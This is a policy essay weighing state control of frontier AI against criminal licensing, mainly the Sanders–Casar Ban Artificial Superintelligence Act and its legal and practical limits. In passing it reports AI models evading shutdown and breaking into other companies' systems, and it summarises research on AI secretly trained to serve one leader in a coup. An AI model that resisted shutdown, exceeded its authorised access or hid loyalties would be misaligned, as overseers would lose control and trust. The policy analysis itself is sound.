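Chinese officials have gone further in controlling people, although most of the evidence comes from press reports. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

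The government also has some control over the companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. When Meta agreed in late 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal broke export control law. Founders who move their company abroad may therefore still need Beijing's approval to sell it.

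Restricting staff can keep tacit knowledge in the country, which American chip controls are not designed to do. It may also persuade talented people to leave early or never return. China's AI industry is still not a single state project, although American advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI sometimes talk as if it were. DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and several smaller firms compete with one another.

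### Would a state keep the models safer from thieves?

Security is the best argument for state control. Few companies can match a government's ability to investigate employees' backgrounds, watch for foreign spies and put computers on isolated sites. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's conference rooms. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, though he did not claim that a foreign state was behind it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, says the Chinese government may already be stealing model weights, but he does not say how anyone would know.

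A secret project would also give others fewer opportunities to steal or copy its models. Companies that sell access to a model have to run copies of it in many data centres, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. A project with no customers could keep its model's weights in one or two places.

Spies got information out of Los Alamos even though the Manhattan Project had no customers. A single theft would do more damage to an AI project, because a thief can use stolen weights at once. A state project would also be a more tempting target than any one company. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 paper from the research group Forethought, reaches no firm conclusion on whether centralising would improve security overall, partly for this reason.

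A government can demand better security without taking over AI companies. Private companies build American submarines and fighter aircraft under strict secrecy rules. Wiblin suggests a law that would require AI companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and he expects it could win support from both parties. Such a law would provide less protection than a closed site, but people could keep using the models.

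### One project instead of a race

Supporters of a single project hope it would allow more caution. As long as several companies compete, each has a reason to release a model before it finishes testing. If they merged, the combined project could use some of its lead to work on safety.

This assumes that developers hurry because of domestic rivals. The Manhattan Project had none, and its leaders hurried because they feared Germany. A project can also easily continue for other reasons once the original one is gone. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work went on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned of this evidence, and hardly anyone followed him.

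A merger could also intensify the race with other countries. Forethought concluded that it would reduce competition among Western companies but might push China to try harder, so the overall effect is unclear. The nuclear precedents support this worry, since Stalin made the atomic bomb, and later the hydrogen bomb, an urgent priority only after hearing of the American ones. Xi Jinping might respond the same way to an openly declared American project to build AGI first.

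China may race whatever the United States does, since its companies already want to catch up and its government supports them. In that case an American project would add little to the race. But it would still make an agreement harder, because an army that runs its country's AI work is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 that plans for strict worldwide control of AI would fail because some governments would refuse to join or would cheat. The Soviet biological programme supports his point about cheating. His argument is weaker against controls within one country, which need no foreign consent.

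Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise but expects that a government project would aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore advises the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning that goal if the safety problems prove too hard. That is good advice, but officials who had won their budget by promising to beat China would find it difficult to follow.

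### Who could stop it?

A government can order a project it owns to stop, but may have to go to court to stop a company it regulates. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme with an announcement, but the armed forces did not much want those weapons. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had less success ending the Soviet programme, whose officials valued their weapons. A military AI project would probably be more like the Soviet case, since the armed forces would value the product and few outsiders could check what managers told the president.

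Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several ways to ensure that an order to stop would work. The project would set danger thresholds in advance. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency halt, and nobody could start the next stage without making a case that it was safe. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block training of new models.

Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to get alerts to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one. But CRITIC alerts usually concern threats from abroad. An engineer who warns that the project itself has gone wrong is criticising the people who control his career, and faster delivery does not help much with that. The paper therefore proposes a dissent channel in which a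 representative speaks for the employee, who stays anonymous.

California is considering letting the state shut down dangerous AI systems without owning them. In November 2026, the panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can switch them off. The legislature has not passed either measure. Neither these measures nor nationalization would work on a model that people had already downloaded.

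### Power in fewer hands

Forethought's main reason for opposing a single project was the power it would give to whoever ran it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might help someone seize power. Today, a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can stop it if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did most of their work, their cooperation would matter less. The paper warns about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems secretly trained to serve one, and a small group having sole access to the best models. It recommends rules against AI systems being loyal to individuals, audits of the training process, and shared access for several branches of government.

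The history of the intelligence agencies is more relevant to AI than the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman did not use the bombs to stay in office, but that offers little reassurance about AI, because bombs are no use for reading letters, following opponents or running a ministry. From 1945 to 1975 the National Security Agency and its predecessors collected copies of international telegrams from American cable companies without warrants, and a Senate committee made this public only after thirty years. The agency could use only as many telegrams as people could read, a limit that an AI system would remove.

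The dispute over Claude is partly about the same problem. Anthropic tried to limit what the military could do with it, which is a real check if officials ever want to break the law, but Anthropic is a private company that nobody elected. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". He has a fair point about operations, but if the government owned the only frontier project, no private company could set such limits. With several suppliers, each company can refuse and the military can buy elsewhere.

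Company heads could abuse powerful AI too, as Davidson and colleagues stress. If one company pulled far ahead of the others, a public project that answered to Congress and the courts might be safer than that company. In late 2026 several companies had models near the frontier, so a merger would have created the concentration of power it was supposed to manage.

### Scrutiny and staff

Secrecy kept workers at Oak Ridge and villagers near Mayak from learning what could kill them. The public knows about the visa applications because Anthropic disclosed them. A military project could have classified the same incident, and Congress might have heard about it years later or never.

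Private companies are not very open either. They choose most of what they publish, and they usually pay the people who check them. In October an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Newsom's panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning their work. It also suggested cutting the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes are meant to reduce the problems caused by company secrecy, but they would be much harder to apply to a classified programme because the state would be checking itself.

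AI also gets a kind of inspection that no nuclear plant had, because millions of people use the models every day and complain in public about what goes wrong. A project that served only the government would lose this. It could offer the public an older version, but users would then find the faults in that version rather than in the current one.

A project would lose some of its staff in a takeover. Many AI researchers dislike military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Many others would be ineligible, since American security clearances are normally open only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Some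 of them have since become citizens, but a project that excluded those who have not would send skilled people to its rivals.

The government could grant exceptions, as it did during the war. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942. A rule that admitted only Americans would have excluded Fermi from the project, along with Klaus Fuchs, who spied at Los Alamos. It would not have stopped the other three known spies there, who were Americans.

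## Would criminal licensing of AI development work?

A government that does not want to run AI development can leave it to private companies and make unlicensed work a crime. Such a law would probably work well on large American developers, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. It would do little to stop people from adapting models they have already downloaded, and its effect on developers abroad would depend on how much they need American chips and customers. The main proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

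### What the bill would forbid

The bill combines a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence with a licensing system. The sponsors' announcement, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' early summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The change matters because some people would argue that current models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

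HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban also covers owning or funding superintelligence, and extends to systems that show warning signs of it, including evading shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and improving themselves. The sponsors justify the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) by citing cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. By that account, some existing models have already shown one of the warning signs, so this part of the ban could apply very soon.

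The licensing system would apply to "advanced" AI, which generally means any system trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Standard. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that much compute in 2023 and Grok 4 about fifty times as much in 2025, so the bill would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

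Development would first stop. Until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change how it behaves.) The pause would have no set end date, so a president or Senate could prolong it by leaving the department's top posts empty.

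After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute a covered model and approval before deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect, change or disable one. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

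Penalties depend on who breaks the law. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. HK01 reports that other employees would face a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit its assets, and the government could dissolve it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

In American criminal law, a person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would have to show that an executive knew of the risk, but not that the executive intended to break the law.

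### Are the penalties like the nuclear ones?

The sponsors describe the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", which is wrong for the main nuclear offence. Taking part in developing an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years and up to life. The sponsors may have been thinking of the law against helping a terrorist power's weapons programme, which carries up to 20 years.

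The nuclear crime closest to training a large model without authorisation is running a reactor without a licence. It normally carries up to ten years in prison, half the maximum in the bill.

The bill is also stricter about intent than the atomic weapons ban, which punishes people who act knowingly. Hardly anyone could build a bomb by accident, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A law that required proof of knowledge would rarely lead to their conviction, so recklessness is a sensible standard for AI. It does mean that someone could go to prison for creating a system they had hoped not to create.

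### Four other designs

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, relies on testing and fines. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for dangerous behaviour. Developers that did not cooperate would pay at least $1 million a day. A rich company might simply pay, since a year of refusal at that rate would cost $365 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Under the bill, the department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

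In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, published a model bill that sorted AI systems into tiers by risk and required permits for the riskier ones, enforced by civil and criminal liability. The bill also provided for tracking advanced chips and let makers of narrow tools, such as self-driving cars, apply for a quick exemption. The exemption would have spared many harmless products a full review, which a compute threshold alone does not do.

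The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits useless.

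In Congress, the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office outlines a lighter approach, with safety frameworks for frontier developers and independent organisations to verify them.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Main requirement | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP, adjusted yearly | Pause, then authorisation | Up to 20 years in prison |
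| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Government testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Part of a system of tiers | Permits for riskier systems | Civil and criminal liability |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored chips, limits on research | Each member's own laws, and pressure on states that cheat |

### Could any of this pass?

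President Trump's policy is against licensing. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, though it includes national security measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an order he signed in June 2026, which set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Congress could still pass a licensing law despite an executive order, but Trump could veto it.

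Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and it was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda on "day 1". Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support this.

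Even a united party would have trouble passing the bill. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The current versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the election and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A narrower law has a better chance. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Casar replied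 that slowing down was not enough.

### An executive at a large laboratory

The bill would clearly bind the head of a large AI company, who decides what it trains. A forbidden training run would also be hard to hide, because a company that needed authorisation would already have told the department where its computers were, and inspectors with full access could check what the chips were doing.

Staff would be another source of information. The Los Angeles Times reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill, and people willing to do that might well report a violation. The 10-year industry ban would also give engineers a strong personal reason to refuse an illegal order.

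Deterrence should work because an executive who broke the law would probably get caught. The large AI companies have too much to lose to do forbidden work in secret, just as General Electric and Dow Chemical had too much to lose to do forbidden centrifuge work in secret.

The law would be less effective against honest misjudgement. An executive with a valid licence might approve a training run expecting a modest improvement and end up with a model that could evade shutdown. The threat of prison cannot make people better at predicting what a model will do, though it can make them take a warning seriously.

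### A small team with an open-weight model

Suppose five graduate students want to fine-tune a downloaded model to summarise medical records. Whether the bill would bind them during the pause depends on how much compute the original developer used. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, so the bill would forbid fine-tuning it. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, so the students could fine-tune it, even though DeepSeek reported that the model did better than Llama 3.1 on most tests. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so students using their models might not know whether they were breaking the law.

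Fine-tuning can take so few chips that the authorities would rarely notice a small team doing it. The department would usually learn of the work only if the team published it or somebody reported it.

The students would probably stop anyway, because their university's lawyers would tell them to. People who wanted a model to help with an attack would have much less reason to obey, since they would already be risking long sentences for the attack. The laws on dangerous pathogens had a similar weakness, as the prosecutions of a plague researcher and an art professor showed.

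A better law would focus on the release of weights. Only a few companies can train large models, and most people download them from a few websites, so officials could require authorisation before anyone published a model above the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning could then stay legal unless its purpose was criminal. This would protect the students, but it would come too late for models already public.

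### A developer who moves abroad

American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress did so in the Atomic Energy Act, whose weapons ban covers people inside or outside the country. Sanders and Casar's summaries rely mainly on export controls, allied coordination and international agreements to deal with superintelligence abroad. If the final law did not mention conduct overseas, an American who moved abroad and trained a model there might not be breaking it.

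A developer who moved to a country where unlicensed AI development was legal would be easy to notice, because they would register a company, hire engineers and look for investors openly. Stopping the work would be much harder. Most extradition treaties cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, so the host government could not normally extradite the developer even if it wanted to.

The United States would still have some influence. A foreign company would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced model to American customers, and few investors would want to give up that market. The government could also block chip sales abroad. But a developer who moved to Britain or France could probably still buy American chips without a licence, unless the government tightened its export rules for allies.

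So a licensing law would deter commercial developers from leaving as long as the American market was worth more to them than the freedom to work elsewhere. It would do little to deter a state-backed project. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that this is a reason to seek an international agreement, which they also want. But American companies might have to wait years for one while their foreign competitors kept developing AI.

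### The threshold ages and the definition is vague

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how many chips a training run uses and for how long, and can work out before the run starts whether it needs authorisation. But training becomes more efficient over time. If efficiency triples each year, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by nearly 99 per cent in four years to keep covering the same level of ability.

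The bill anticipates this by providing for annual changes to the threshold, which is better than a number fixed by Congress. But each time the department lowered the threshold, the law would cover more developers, including universities and small firms, and the department would have to inspect all of them. Industry would also press the secretary to raise the threshold so that each new generation of products did not need a long review.

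The ban on superintelligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do. But there is no agreed test for whether an AI exceeds people across most domains, so companies and the department would argue over every benchmark. A prosecutor could prove a violation of the threshold much more easily, though the ban is much closer to what the sponsors fear. A law probably needs both kinds of rule. Developers who cross the threshold would have to submit to inspection, and could release only what passed tests for dangerous abilities.

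### Would the courts allow it?

Mark and Scher (2025) sort the likely legal challenges to regulating AI research into three groups: the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. They conclude that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it carefully. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states, but the Fifth imposes similar duties of fairness on Congress.

The free speech risk depends on which activity is licensed. Running thousands of chips for months looks more like operating a plant than speaking, so a court would probably treat a limit on training as a limit on conduct. A research paper is speech, and under *Junger* the First Amendment also protects source code, though not absolutely. Model weights are somewhere in between. People cannot read them as they read source code, so they resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority took no position.

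The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limits on research would therefore be harder to defend in an American court than the Sanders and Casar bill. A rule that stopped scientists from publishing more efficient training methods would restrict ideas directly, and the government would have to show why each one was dangerous. Yet without some such rule, efficiency gains make every compute threshold less effective, so courts are most likely to strike down the measure that would do most to preserve the limits.

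Although the *Bernstein* opinion is not binding, a drafter would be wise to meet its procedural objections by giving the department deadlines and applicants a right of appeal. An open-ended pause is riskier. If it applied to the publication of software and lasted for years because nobody had staffed the department, a judge might well see it as an indefinite restraint on speech.

Courts have also become less willing to let agencies expand their powers. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A statute that explicitly creates an AI licence is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than an attempt to base one on an old law. Congress can probably also let the secretary change the threshold, even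 though that would change what counts as a crime. In 1991 the court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add to the list of illegal drugs.

The definition of superintelligence may be the weakest point. Criminal laws have to give people fair notice of what they forbid, and "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" is vague. A defendant could argue that no engineer could tell in advance what the law covered.

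### Who would benefit from the licences?

Licensing tends to help companies that are already large. During the pause, established developers could keep selling the models they had released, while a newcomer with a finished model could not launch it. Afterwards, every developer would have to pay for lawyers, security and inspections, which a company with billions in revenue can more easily afford. Amodei says Anthropic already does much of what he wants the law to require. His proposal may be sincere, but Anthropic would have to spend less to comply than a new competitor would.

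A compute threshold protects the smallest firms but not every start-up, since many young AI companies could raise the money for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The government could reduce, but not eliminate, small developers' disadvantage by basing fees on revenue and paying to test their models. The public may accept less competition if it thinks the danger is serious.

The regulator may also favour its political allies. Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* warns about this. It also doubts that Washington could manage the job, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in the 2025 fiscal year, though it concedes that the loss proves nothing about AI. The warning about politics has better support, because a federal judge found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. An official who could withdraw a company's licence could punish it much more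 severely, by closing it.

Congress could give licensing to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, as it did with nuclear reactors, instead of a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. That would help less than it once would have, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such bodies while their lawsuits continued. Judging by the sponsors' summaries, the department would not also have the job of promoting AI, so it would at least avoid the conflict of interest that ruined the Atomic Energy Commission's reputation.

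### Would developers stop reporting problems?

Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI behaviour comes from the companies that develop AI. The sponsors' list of incidents depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged. A law that punishes recklessness could discourage such openness, because an internal memo about a risk is evidence that an executive knew of it. Company lawyers might advise safety staff to write less down, or to avoid tests that might produce awkward results. They could point to Thomas Butler, whose report of missing plague samples led to his prosecution.

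One solution comes from American aviation, where pilots have been able to report their mistakes since 1976 to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect companies and employees who report an incident within a few days, and reserve prison for those who hide one or carry on after a warning. It could also make testing compulsory, so that a company could not avoid learning about a danger by not testing for it. The department's access to company records would help, but only with what employees had written down.

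### Which conditions does AI meet?

Licensing has worked best where officials could watch a scarce input, most people doing the work had a lawful business to protect, and other countries had similar rules. The table compares these and other conditions for training a large model and for adapting an open-weight one.

| Condition | Where it helped or failed before | Training a large model | Adapting an open-weight model |
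|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input with few suppliers | Helped to keep bomb material from private groups | Met for new chips | Not met |
| Lawful businesses do most of the work | Helped to keep American firms out of centrifuges | Met | Partly met |
| Inspectors can recognise forbidden work | Failed with Soviet biological laboratories | Met only with access inside the site | Rarely met |
| Nobody can copy the product | Failed with encryption | Not met if the weights leak | Not met |
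| Other countries have similar rules | Failed with commercial satellites | Not met | Not met |
| The work stays difficult | Failed with centrifuges | Not met for a fixed level of ability | Not met |

The first two conditions support licensing large training runs now, while few organisations can carry them out. Because of the last three, the same licence would protect less each year. A government could slow that decline by requiring licence holders to keep model weights under strong security. It could do much less about algorithms that foreign researchers publish, and a licence required only of American companies gives those researchers no reason to stop.
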